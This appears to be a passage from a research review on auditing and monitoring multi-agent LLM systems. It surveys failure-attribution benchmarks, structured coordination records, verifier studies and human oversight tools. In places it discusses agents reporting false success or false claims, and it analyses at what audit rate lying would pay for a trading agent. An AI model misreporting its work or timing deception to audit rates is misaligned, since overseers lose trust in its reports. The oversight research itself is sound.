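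Three annotators labelled TraceElephant's runs. Their first-round agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They then resolved doubtful cases together, so the final labels are unanimous, although the annotators initially disagreed on some of them.

Agreement can be much lower when annotators may choose more than one step. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently examined every step of 289 failed runs and marked each step they thought contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some disagreements came from different ideas of a good plan. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another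 would accept starting with code.

The paper concludes that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. Models ranked the experts' choices well above chance, but ranking scores aren't comparable with exact-step accuracy, so they can't show how much of the earlier difficulty came from the labels. For an auditor, a short list of candidate steps with reasons may convey the uncertainty more accurately than a single verdict.

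Researchers can avoid disputed labels by planting errors themselves, so that the cause of each failure is known. *ReCast* (2026) describes the benchmark Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 successful runs that its designers made fail by inserting an error. But planted errors can be unusually easy to recognize. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a simple classifier based on word frequencies was correct on 65.7% of planted failures, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 did better on natural failures. A method can therefore score well on planted errors by learning their wording.

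### What the missing inputs are worth

TraceElephant's runs come from three systems. Magentic-One supplied 91, and Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, supplied 85. The other 44 come from SWE-agent, a single coding agent whose planning and tool modules the benchmark treats as separate components.

A program between each system and its language model recorded the runs by logging every request and reply, without any change to the agents, much like the outside logger in the ledger experiments. Each recorded step therefore includes the full text the agent received, its reply, and any tool results. Metadata for the whole run covers the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code.

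Who&When may contain an agent's stated reasoning, but not the exact history and instructions the agent had when it wrote that reasoning. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that for at least 21% of Who&When's failures, a developer can't reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone.

The researchers tested the effect of these gaps by removing information from TraceElephant's traces. GPT-4o either read the trace in one go or worked as an agent that could choose steps and open their details. GPT-4o also had the correct answer or test result.

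| Information available | One reading: agent | One reading: step | Exploring agent: agent | Exploring agent: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete trace | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No metadata | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Outputs only | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

With the exploring agent, restoring both inputs and metadata raised agent accuracy from 0.54 to 0.66 and step accuracy from 0.17 to 0.30. The paper reports these as improvements of 22% and 76%:

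$$
\frac{0.66 - 0.54}{0.54} \approx 22\% \qquad\qquad \frac{0.30 - 0.17}{0.17} \approx 76\%
$$

The absolute gains are almost equal, at 12 and 13 percentage points, or somewhat under 30 more correct answers each in 220 runs. The paper concludes that finding the step depends more on missing information than finding the agent does, but that holds only for the relative gains, because step accuracy started so low.

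Inputs without metadata added 6 points to the exploring agent's step accuracy, metadata without inputs added 2, and both together added 13. An investigator probably needs an agent's instructions to judge whether the agent responded properly to its inputs. The combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains by only about 11 runs, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

These results suggest that the main problem is information missing from the logs. GPT-4o did better with a complete trace than with a log of outputs, even though the trace is longer. Letting the model explore the same trace instead of reading it once raised step accuracy by only 1 or 2 points.

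How the log is presented also affects accuracy. The same model's step accuracy was 28.1% when it read the complete traces all at once and 16.7% when it read them one step at a time, possibly because the growing input became too long for it to use well. On Who&When, some models more than doubled their step accuracy when Bakish and colleagues did nothing more than group the log by agent. Nobody has tried all the combinations on one set of runs, so we don't know how much of the difficulty each explanation accounts for.

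Reconstruction can recover some of the context in which an agent acted. For each step, *CoLFA* (2026) lists the earlier requirements and inputs that the step appears to draw on, with their authors and positions. A model can then compare the step with its sources and judge whether the agent received wrong input or mishandled correct input. But the list can include only text that the log contains. It could not include the faulty summary in the recycling run if nobody had saved the researcher's input.

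### Removing one kind of information at a time

Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, removed more specific fields from artificial runs. In each faulty run, one component chooses a reference that exists but leads to the wrong record, and nothing looks wrong at that point. Several steps later, another component follows the reference and updates that record, and a final check reports the mismatch. The recycling team made a similar mistake when it used the draft council report.

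Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, searched each of 144 faulty runs for the step where the wrong choice arose. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among them.

| Information available | Right step |
|---|---|
| Complete trace | 40.3% to 100% |
| No decision content (which reference a component chose) | 0% |
| No provenance (what each reference points to) | 9.0% to 66.0% |
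| No general inputs, outputs, tool results or state changes | 81.2% to 100% |
| Only identities, decisions, provenance and the final check's evidence | 86.1% to 100% |
| As above, without identities | 5.6% to 61.8% |

The designers paired each faulty run with another in which the same fault arose at a different step. Without the decision content, the two runs look identical, so no investigator could reliably tell at which step the fault arose. Guessing between the two steps could still have given some correct answers, but the models got none because 98.1% of their answers named the step where the wrong reference took effect.

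Four of the models did as well or better without the general inputs and outputs, which seems to contradict TraceElephant. This is probably because these traces store the decisive choice in its own field. In an ordinary run, an investigator has to extract that choice from the text an agent read and wrote.

A record can also be enough to detect a failure but not to find its origin. Zhu and Pu made a version of the record limited to fields with direct equivalents in OpenTelemetry's general conventions. All five models recognized nearly every failed run from it, but none found the origin in more than 0.5% of cases. A company with a monitoring dashboard might therefore learn promptly that its agents had failed but lack the records an auditor needs to find where the failure began.

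On TraceElephant's natural failures, the same five models found the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of runs, and in none after the researchers redacted the contents. GPT-4o, which is much older than most of these models, scored 30%. The difference is weak evidence of the models' relative ability, because the researchers cut each request to 3,000 characters for the five models and used a different procedure.

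Some models also named a single origin of the failure when the evidence was too ambiguous to identify one. Zhu and Pu gave the models detailed but ambiguous traces and told them to say when the evidence was insufficient. Claude Opus 5 still named one origin 12.5% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.4% and GPT-5.5 87.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did so every time.

Asking the models to rule out alternative origins first reduced the rate to 0% for Claude, 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38.9% for GPT-5.5, but had no effect on the other two. It also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline to answer 34.0% of the cases that had an answer, up from 24.3%. An auditor who receives a confident verdict from a model therefore has to check separately whether the record could support any verdict.

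### Early errors and replay

Even with TraceElephant's complete traces, GPT-4o missed about 70% of decisive steps. Early errors in Magentic-One's runs were the hardest to find, with step accuracy of 8% for errors in the first third of the timeline, 19% in the second and 52% in the last. Most of Magentic-One's decisive errors came early. A bad plan or assignment may cause no visible trouble until the agents have searched, failed and revised the plan several times.

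Models tend to mistake the step where an error appears for its cause. *AgentTrace* (2026) categorized 173 mistakes made by a model that had to find the earliest cause of a failure. The prompt had told the model where the error appeared, and in 82 of the mistakes (47.4%) the model chose that same step as the cause.

An investigator who can rerun the system can test a suspicion directly. TraceElephant's replay method starts with up to three candidate steps and a statement of what each agent should have done. It reruns the task, changes the input at the suspected step to steer the agent away from the mistake, and checks the next three steps. If the behavior improves as expected, the candidate becomes more credible. Rerunning the recycling team's 10:14 step with the correction restored would be such a test.

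Replay raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% (67 to 73 correct) and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. When the correct answer to the task was withheld, step accuracy rose from 26.1% to 27.6%. These are small gains for a method that needs a working copy of the whole system, which an outside auditor may not get.

The test also checks less than the definition of a decisive step requires, since three improved steps don't show that the task would have succeeded. The researchers stopped at three steps because longer reruns pick up more random variation and many tasks failed even after a correction. The limited gain partly reflects this choice and partly the candidates, since a rerun can't confirm a step the investigator never suspected.

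### A record of tasks and obligations against a free-form trace

Early errors often concern the plan and the division of work, which a coordination record represents explicitly. The closest test of whether such a record helps a monitor is in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation–Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The system, iCORE, represents the state of a team's work in three linked parts:

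$$
X = (G, Q, \Pi)
$$

$G$ is a graph of what the agents did and produced. $Q$ is a graph of obligations, meaning pieces of work, with their dependencies, current assignee and status. The status can be open, ready, blocked, closed, submitted, accepted, rejected or invalid. $\Pi$ links each action to the obligations it changed and stores the evidence for the change. For the recycling team, $G$ might contain the checker's reading of the final report, $Q$ the task of checking the rate, and $\Pi$ the evidence connecting the reading to the completed check.

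iCORE calculates two measures from this state. *Work soundness* is the weighted share of obligations for which every current claim that matters has valid evidence:

$$
\text{soundness} = \frac{\sum_q w_q J(q)}{\sum_q w_q}
$$

Here $w_q$ is the weight of obligation $q$, and $J(q)$ is 1 if its claims are justified and 0 otherwise. *Assignment stability* is the share of obligations for which no other available agent has an estimated value more than 0.05 higher than the assigned agent, on a scale from 0 to 1.

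The experiments used small artificial tasks, such as solving four subtasks whose answers must add up to 10. The researchers introduced faults by removing evidence, giving work to unsuitable agents or making agents wait. A small neural network chose the agents' actions in 540 runs, and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, chose them from a list in another 108.

Before each action took effect, monitors with different information judged whether it would leave work unsupported or badly assigned. The F1 scores below combine the share of defects a monitor found with the share of its alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

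| Information available to the monitor | Unsupported work: 540 runs | Unsupported work: 108 runs | Bad assignment: 540 runs | Bad assignment: 108 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and products only ($G$) | 0.810 | 0.952 | 0 | 0 |
| Obligations and assignments only ($Q$) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Free-form trace, read by a judge | 0.592 | 0.640 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| All three linked parts | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

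A task list alone revealed every bad assignment but no unsupported work. A simple coordination record with owners and statuses can look complete while containing no evidence that anyone did the work properly.

The perfect scores in the last row are unsurprising, because the researchers defined both kinds of defect in terms of the three linked parts, and a monitor that reads all three only has to apply the definitions. The scores show that the state contains the information needed to apply them, but not that the definitions cover the failures an auditor would care about.

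The comparison with the free-form trace was also lopsided. In the 540 runs, a program stood in for a language model as the judge. When a diagnosis suggested alternatives, the program chose the first one 70% of the time and otherwise picked at random. In the other 108, the judge was the same tiny model that chose the actions, and it saw only the last 12 events, with no direct access to the assignments or the evidence links. Its low scores could therefore come from a weak model or missing information as easily as from free-form text. A current frontier model with the whole trace might do far better.

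Zhang, Yang and colleagues also sent iCORE's diagnoses back to the agents during the run. Compared with monitoring the same state without intervening, this raised performance on the final task from 0.638 to 0.789 in the larger set and from 0.356 to 0.667 with the language model. A checkable record can therefore help a team correct itself, at least in tasks like these. The experiment doesn't measure how easy the runs would be to audit later, because no auditor investigated a finished run and no monitor had to name the step that caused a failure.

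The measures also depend on the program that validates the evidence. In one test, the researchers made this program accept wrong results 65% of the time. Final performance fell from 1.000 to 0.704, but iCORE's overall quality score, the average of soundness and stability, fell only from 0.818 to 0.812.

### What a coordination record would supply

iCORE deliberately leaves out private prompts and hidden reasoning, and it counts only observable actions and products as support for a claim. Most coordination records would also lack much of what TraceElephant restored.

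| Information in TraceElephant | Ordinary coordination record |
|---|---|
| The task | Usually present |
| Who was responsible for what | Present, as owners of tasks and decisions |
| Agents' prompts and tools, and the system's code | Absent |
| The exact text each agent received | Absent, unless software builds it from the record by fixed rules |
| Agents' outputs | Only what they entered in the record |
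| Tool calls and results | Only those that an entry cites |

An ordinary coordination record would thus restore part of the metadata and almost none of the inputs. In TraceElephant, all the metadata added only 2 points to step accuracy when the inputs were missing. But that figure is a poor estimate of what a coordination record would add, because the record also has links and statuses that TraceElephant's metadata lacks. Nobody has tested such a record on the same runs.

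Zhu and Pu's results are more encouraging for explicit records. Their models found most planted faults using only identities, decisions, provenance and evidence from a final check, and a good coordination record has fields for all of these. But software generated those fields accurately in their experiment, whereas in a real team the provenance would often be only an agent's own statement.

PatchBoard comes closer to supplying the inputs because an auditor can rebuild each worker's view of the shared document. The auditor would still have to get the worker's instructions and any outside material from elsewhere. A team that coordinates through messages can also keep its inputs. The program that recorded TraceElephant's runs saved the agents' inputs without changing how they communicated.

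## Whether people find more faults with structured views than with raw logs

Language models did nearly all the investigating in those experiments, but a person often has to make or approve the final judgment. People tire of long logs, skip passages and lose their place. Dai and colleagues' volunteers often failed to name the fault even on short coding runs. Several research groups have tested whether people do better with an organized view of a run than with its raw log.

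In all of these studies, the researchers or their software made the structured view from a run's logs, sometimes with extra information, and the agents never used it to coordinate. No published experiment seems to have asked people to audit the same tasks done once by agents that share a structured record and once by agents that exchange messages. A fair comparison would be hard because the two teams would make different mistakes. Researchers would have to plant matching faults in both teams' runs and include some runs without faults to count false alarms.

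### Developers reported more failures with DiLLS

In DiLLS, Sheng and colleagues present the three layers of a run as linked views. The first view is a table of the orchestrator's successive plans. It shows whether each action in a plan succeeded, failed or never started, which agents worked on it, and where they stopped making progress. Clicking a stretch of progress opens a list of the operations behind it, and clicking an operation opens the log.

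Twelve people who had built multi-agent systems each diagnosed two failed runs of Magentic-One, one with DiLLS and one with a chronological log. They had 20 minutes for each run. The researchers used four runs and balanced them across the two conditions.

| Measure | Chronological log | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Failures that all three people examining a run reported | 20% | 58% |
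| Failures that only one of the three reported | 50% | 17% |

The differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. The gains were largest for bad plans and actions the agents skipped, which are hard to see without an overview. One participant said that checking the log for skipped actions meant constantly scrolling between plans and operations, and that the results were often inaccurate.

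These gains are the most likely to carry over to a coordination record, because it would also show tasks, owners and statuses. However, DiLLS got its statuses by prompting the system for progress reports. In a coordination record, the agents often update the statuses themselves, and Anthropic warns that its agents sometimes fail to do so.

Sheng and colleagues did not check whether the reported failures were real, because they considered a correct answer too hard to establish. They instead asked participants to point to evidence for each failure. The longer lists could therefore contain more mistaken reports, more real failures, or both, and participants' higher confidence doesn't help to tell which.

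The greater agreement is somewhat better evidence, because even TraceElephant's annotators, who had complete traces, initially disagreed about many steps. But DiLLS marks failed actions the same way for everyone, so three people may have agreed because they followed the same marks.

Besides layout, the two conditions also differed in training and in the information shown. Participants had a five-minute tutorial and 15 minutes of practice with DiLLS, and the paper describes no equivalent for the log. DiLLS also displayed information that the log lacked, such as the agents' own assessments of their progress. One participant questioned one of these assessments because the agents had counted a step as progress although it achieved no more than the previous plan had. After looking into it, she concluded that the agents had overlooked some of what they had already learned.

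### Studies with known answers

Three other studies used questions or faults with known answers, so the researchers could also count mistakes. None of them involved a record from a coordinating team.

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) describes a debugger for software-development agents. It presents a run as two parallel conversations, one between the agent's program and the language model and the other between the program and its tools, with a one-sentence summary of each event. Six students and doctoral candidates used AgentStepper, while another six read the agents' console output and log files in a code editor. None of the participants had developed the agents, so they resembled auditors more than most people who debug software do.

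*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of VibeTrace, a tool that draws a coding agent's run as a tree of steps. Twenty people each answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real coding sessions, five with VibeTrace and five with the ordinary terminal display.

*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) compared raw traces with a structured report containing a diagram, a diagnosis and suggested fixes. Ten of the 20 participants were software developers, and the others worked in areas such as design and product management.

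| Study | Task | Raw log or trace | Structured view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter and Pradel | Identify a bug in the agent's program | 2 of 12 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Hutter and Pradel | Answer 14 questions about a run | 64% median score | 67% median score |
| Yan and colleagues | Answer multiple-choice questions | 76% correct in 99.7 seconds | 95% correct in 44.0 seconds |
| Joshi, developers | Name the root cause | 42% correct in 8.4 minutes | 89% correct in 3.0 minutes |
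| Joshi, others | Name the root cause | 18% correct in 12.8 minutes | 76% correct in 4.2 minutes |

The structured view did better in every row, but for different reasons. One of the AgentStepper bugs stopped a repair agent from applying its changes to the code, although the agent's tool reported success each time. AgentStepper shows the state of the code after every tool call, so a user could see that nothing had changed. Hutter and Pradel acknowledge that this information is very hard to get from the logs alone. So part of the gain came from recording more information, as it did when TraceElephant restored agents' inputs.

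The study also had very few participants. Hutter and Pradel report a statistically significant difference for both bugs, but the counts for each were three of five people against one of six, after they excluded one person who already knew the agents. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.24 for each bug, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result is promising, but chance could explain it.

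Participants' understanding of a run barely improved. They answered 14 questions about it, ranging from the agent's overall goal to which packages it had installed, and scores varied widely within both groups. People who knew more about LLM agents generally scored higher, whichever tool they used.

VibeTrace is the most direct evidence that a better layout helps, because people answered the same questions about the same excerpts in both formats. But each excerpt covered only part of a session, and people could tell from the answer options what to look for. An auditor, by contrast, has to decide which questions to ask and may need hours to answer them.

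Joshi's study found the largest gains, but they are the hardest to attribute to structure. The report stated the root cause, so participants could have repeated it without understanding the trace. In a middle condition, people had the raw trace and an explanation from a chatbot of their choice. This raised accuracy to 68% for developers and 52% for the others, so an ordinary explanation produced more than half of the improvement.

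The program that classified failures for the report was right in 26 of 32 cases. Joshi doesn't say how people did when it was wrong, so it's unclear whether they checked its diagnosis. The paper's figures also deserve some caution because they are inconsistent. A table lists one planning failure out of 32, but the paper later gives the share as 43.8%.

### Deciding whether anything went wrong

Someone who knows that a run failed can keep looking until they find a cause, but an auditor may first have to decide whether there is a fault at all. The evidence that structured views help with that decision is weaker than the evidence that they help people find the cause of a known failure.

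Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They used Magentic-UI, a system in which agents carry out tasks in a web browser while a person supervises, and ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first, people used the system as it was. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common error, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of them got the correct answer.

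The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished runs. A flowchart showed the main steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each design was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

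When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes it easy to see that an agent visited the right website and compared the prices, but not that it misread one of them. Many of the displays and graphs described so far also emphasize process.

In the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full trace and compared the new interface with the existing one. Each person judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below were calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

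| Measure | Existing interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers that people accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer, out of 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

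Overall accuracy rose from 73% with the existing interface to 77%, but people caught the same number of wrong answers. The whole gain came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the existing interface.

The change in confidence is more worrying. People using the existing interface were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so an organization could have sent low-confidence cases to a second reviewer. That difference disappeared with the new interface.

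The checklist may have contributed to this. The researchers wrote it by hand and deliberately followed the agent's account of the run, so a requirement got a green check mark if the trace recorded it as met, even when it wasn't. In the recycling run, "figures checked" could have got a check mark based on the researcher's message, and a reviewer in a hurry might not have looked further.

These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in confidence on missed errors runs from almost no effect to a very large one. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden an advantage of the new interface. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday work.

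These results don't necessarily conflict with those for DiLLS. A developer can start from an action marked as failed and open the log to find out what happened, but a reviewer who sees an action marked as successful may decide there is no need to look. The same display could therefore help people explain known failures and make them more likely to miss unknown ones. Testing this would require an experiment with DiLLS that included successful runs.

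### Workload and confidence

The most consistent finding is that people prefer organized views and find them less tiring. DiLLS lowered participants' scores on a standard workload questionnaire. With AgentStepper, average frustration was 2.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.4 for people reading logs.

Several tools have only this kind of evidence. In *XAgen*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners, including two subject experts with little background in AI. Participants wanted to see clearly what each agent did and which one had caused a failure. XAgen draws the log as a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools, and a language model scores each task's output against its goal. Users can comment on an output, and the model takes their comments into account.

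Eight people then tried to improve two badly configured teams of agents, one that designed a web page and one that wrote a section of an academic paper. Each person used XAgen for one team, and raw logs with a commercial monitoring dashboard for the other. They rated XAgen higher on all four measures and liked the flowchart best. Wang, Koh and colleagues didn't measure how quickly or accurately people found errors, and left that to future work.

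Some participants relied heavily on the judge to find the agent responsible for a problem, and some copied its reasons into their revised instructions. One described its feedback as sometimes more thorough than their own. Relying on the judge saves effort if it is right, but the researchers haven't yet tested its accuracy, and a judge that identifies the wrong agent could lead a reviewer to make the same mistake.

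Smaller evaluations follow the same pattern. In *TraceView* (2026), five people rated a tool for viewing program-repair runs. Their median score for whether it was more efficient than raw logs was 5 out of 5, but at least one gave the lowest score for whether they could interpret its graph without guessing. In *Graph of Trace* (2026), experts gave a graph of a scientific agent's work an average of 4.43 for ease of interpretation. Reading the raw dialogue, logs and code received 2.51 for usability, which isn't quite the same measure. The experts also judged 96% of the graph's edges correct, a check that few such projects have made.

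The layout also matters. *ReTrace* (2025) tested two ways of displaying a single model's reasoning. With either display, people identified more of the ways the model had checked its own work than they did with the raw text. On one measure of accuracy, however, the raw text scored higher than one display and lower than the other.

A lighter workload could still improve audits indirectly, because people often don't read everything. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reviews studies of how people read agent traces. In one, four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on and missed details in their assistant's output. In another, 17 developers mostly used spot checks and rules of thumb instead of a full review.

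That second study appears to be *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), in which 12 of the 17 participants worked at the same company. They gave their agents fairly small tasks, which are easier to review afterwards, so full review is probably even rarer on long jobs. A view that makes reading less tiring may lead such people to check more of a run, or they might check the same amount and finish sooner. None of these studies followed people's work long enough to find out.

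### Editing and rerunning messages

Some tools also let people test an explanation by changing the run. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, which saves every agent's state before the team processes each message. A developer can return to an earlier message, edit it and let the agents continue from there. A diagram shows each new attempt as a branch beside the original, so the developer can compare them.

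In the first part of the study, six people looked for errors in two failed Magentic-One runs of 71 and 90 messages. One run was an attempt at the question about presidents' birthplaces that also supplied BLADE's example. Each person examined one run with AGDebugger and the other with a reduced version without the diagram or the ability to go back and edit.

Participants described errors equally well in both conditions, but five of the six preferred the full tool. A preference for a tool is therefore weak evidence that it helps people find faults. Participants still spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading messages before they tried an edit.

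In the second part, eight other people received the list of errors from the first part and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the correct answer. They gave agents more detailed instructions, simplified their tasks or changed the plan. Two of the eight succeeded. The participants rated going back and editing at 4.9 out of 5, higher than the other features, and said it helped them understand why the agents went wrong. This part had no comparison condition, so it can't show whether they understood more than they would have from reading alone.

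An auditor could use a tool like AGDebugger to rerun the recycling team's 10:14 step with the correction restored, but would first need to know that the correction was missing, which AGDebugger can't show if nobody saved the step's input.

One successful rerun is also weak evidence that an edit worked. AGDebugger restores an agent only approximately. For example, it can return a browsing agent to the same page and position, but not to the exact state of the website. The model may also respond differently on a rerun even without an edit. Epperson and colleagues say that how to tell whether an edit had any effect is an open problem. An auditor would have to rerun the step several times with the correction and several times without it.

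## Whether a well-formed record states the truth and the real reasons

Readers of a message log know that any sentence in it could be wrong. They may trust an entry in a coordination record more because it has passed a program's checks, but how much trust it deserves depends on what the program checked.

Suppose the recycling team has corrected its figure, and the researcher adds this decision to the record:

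```json
{"action": "release figures to writer",
 "rests_on": ["C2"],
 "rationale": "The checker confirmed 43% against the final council report."}
```

An auditor needs separate checks to determine whether a record has a valid form, whether it is true, and whether it gives the reason that produced the decision.

| Property | What it means here | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid form | The entry names a permitted action and an existing claim | A program compares it with the schema |
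| Truth | The checker did read the final report, and the report gives 43% | Someone opens the report and the checker's tool call |
| Real reason | The researcher released the figures because of the check | Someone reruns the step without the check to see whether the decision changes |

The entry could be valid and true and still misstate the reason. If the researcher's instructions required it to release the figures by 10:15 whether or not they had been checked, the check did not affect the release. An auditor would want to know that, because the team might release unchecked figures next time.

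### What validation keeps out

*PatchBoard*'s fault-injection experiment distinguishes whether a record is well formed from whether it is true. The researchers planted 200 faults of each of five types in PatchBoard, where a program validates every change, and in the two simpler blackboards from their earlier comparison. The first four rows below give the share of faults that got into the shared state, so lower is better. The last row gives the share of repetitive loops that the system stopped.

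| Planted fault | Plain blackboard | Structured JSON blackboard | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed JSON | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Wrong path or data type | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Unauthorized change | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| False claim | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Loop (share stopped) | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

PatchBoard kept out every malformed or unauthorized change. The observed rate was 0 out of 200, so the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, but the other two systems did far worse.

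PatchBoard accepted 86 of 200 false claims, while the plain blackboard accepted 140. Structured JSON alone made almost no difference, with 132 accepted. *PatchBoard* doesn't explain why the full system did better. A verifier agent may have caught some of the false claims, in which case the improvement came from checking the content and not from the format.

Validation also raises the share of false claims among the faults that get through. Excluding loops, false claims made up about 24% of the faults accepted by the plain blackboard, 42% of those accepted by the structured one, and all of those accepted by PatchBoard. Real runs would have a different mix of faults, but the pattern should be similar. A reader who sees a garbled entry at least knows that an agent was in trouble, but a false claim in PatchBoard's record looks just like a true one.

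The researchers also tested three systems on 240 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose answers require combining facts from several documents. They counted "unsupported" claims, which fit the schema but lack sufficient evidence. The systems were similarly accurate, but Flock had the lowest rate of unsupported claims, although it has no equivalent of PatchBoard's validator. The researchers treat this as a limit of their design, because factual support depends on how agents select evidence and how good the verifier is.

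*PatchBoard* therefore warns that auditable changes "may also create false confidence", and recommends evidence and human review for changes that greatly affect people. No study seems to have measured this effect for coordination records. The closest evidence is that misplaced confidence rose among people who used the new Magentic-UI interface.

### What a "verified" status covers

A record can include a field for whether another agent has verified an entry. This field can mislead if it doesn't specify whether the agent verified the claim, the reason given for it, or both.

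Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, tested how rationales affect a verifier's judgment, using 400 questions that require combining several facts. One model call proposed an answer with a rationale, and a second call, the verifier, judged whether the evidence supported the answer. They kept the evidence and the proposed answer fixed and changed only the rationale.

Passing on the original rationale rather than none changed the accuracy of the final answers by no more than one percentage point. Errors in the rationale had a much larger effect on the verifier's judgment of support. When the researchers replaced a name or date with a wrong one, or made the rationale point to a different answer, the judgment changed in 34% to 55% of cases if the verifier was prompted to check the rationale, and in 10% to 22% if it wasn't. Harmless rewording changed the judgment in at most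 4% of cases.

Many of these changes are reasonable, since a correct answer with a false explanation is partly wrong. But a single verdict doesn't show which part the verifier rejected. On 100 of the questions, Zhang and Wu asked for separate verdicts on the answer and the rationale. When the rationales were corrupted, the verifier judged 84% to 90% of the answers supported but only 11% to 12% of the rationales faithful to the evidence. A schema with separate statuses for the claim and the reason would preserve that difference for an auditor.

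Separate fields still depend on a competent verifier. A human annotator who didn't know the verifier's verdicts examined ten corrupted rationales that the verifier had accepted, and judged nine of them unsupported or unclear. The researchers deliberately selected such cases, so this isn't an overall error rate. Mistakes of this kind also appeared in 11 of 100 unaltered rationales.

### Reasoning artifacts and the cost of checking them

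One proposed remedy is to turn more of an agent's reasoning into claims that a program can check. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, define a reasoning artifact as a pair

$$
r = (c, t)
$$

where $c$ is a set of structured claims and $t$ is a short explanation. The recipient audits a proposal with probability $q$, and each audit checks $B$ claims chosen at random. The text provides context, but acceptance depends mainly on the claims.

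In one experiment, a GPT-4.1 agent proposed trades and another, the risk manager, accepted or rejected them. The trader's record contained four claims: its intent (to reduce risk or to speculate), whether the risk was within the limit, whether exposure to price changes was within bounds, and its confidence. In the comparison condition, the trader submitted only the trade. The risk manager's rules required it to reject borderline trades that came without claims, unless the reported figures were comfortably within the limits.

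The results below are for borderline trades, all of which complied with the limits. "Welfare" is the two agents' combined payoff after deductions for text length, failed audits and the cost of auditing.

| Share of proposals audited | Welfare with artifacts | Welfare with the trade alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 1.61 | 0.13 |
| All | 1.54 | −0.07 |

With artifacts, the risk manager approved more than 96% of these trades at every level of auditing. Without them, it approved about 9% when there were no audits and none when it audited every proposal. With artifacts, auditing every proposal instead of none reduced welfare by about 6%, through the cost of the checks and the penalties for failing them. The researchers chose those prices, so the 6% figure is weak evidence of what checking would cost a real company.

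Bańka and Chudziak conclude that occasional checks are enough to keep agents honest. Their results don't support this very well. Let $V$ be the trader's gain from getting a bad trade approved, $L$ its loss if an audit exposes the false claim, and $p$ the chance of exposure. If honest and dishonest reports cost the same to write, lying stops paying when

$$
p \geq \frac{V}{V+L}
$$

In the test with the strongest incentive to lie, $V$ was 2 and $L$ was 1, so $p$ had to be at least two thirds to deter lying. The risk manager audited only 30% of proposals, so $p$ could not exceed 0.3. Lying should have been advantageous, yet only 0.4% of the approved trades broke the rules. Something other than the threat of audits must have kept the rate low, perhaps GPT-4.1's tendency to report truthfully.

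Audits that checked one claim instead of four raise a similar doubt. The rate of bad approvals was about the same (0.6%, compared with 1.0% for full audits), but the one-claim audits never failed, while 26% of the full audits did. If single claims could reveal the problems that full audits found, checking one of the four at random should have failed at least 6% of the time. Perhaps those problems appear only when a program compares two claims. Either way, an audit that never finds a problem is unlikely to deter a dishonest agent.

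The experiment shows that supplying claims can get good proposals approved when the rules require claims. It can't show whether structured claims work better than ordinary sentences because, as the researchers acknowledge, no condition used free text alone.

Their audits also relied on perfect access to the truth. An auditor could check a risk figure against trading records. The program could check the trader's intent only because the simulation had assigned it, whereas no file contains a real agent's true intent.

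### Whether stated reasons match what drove the decision

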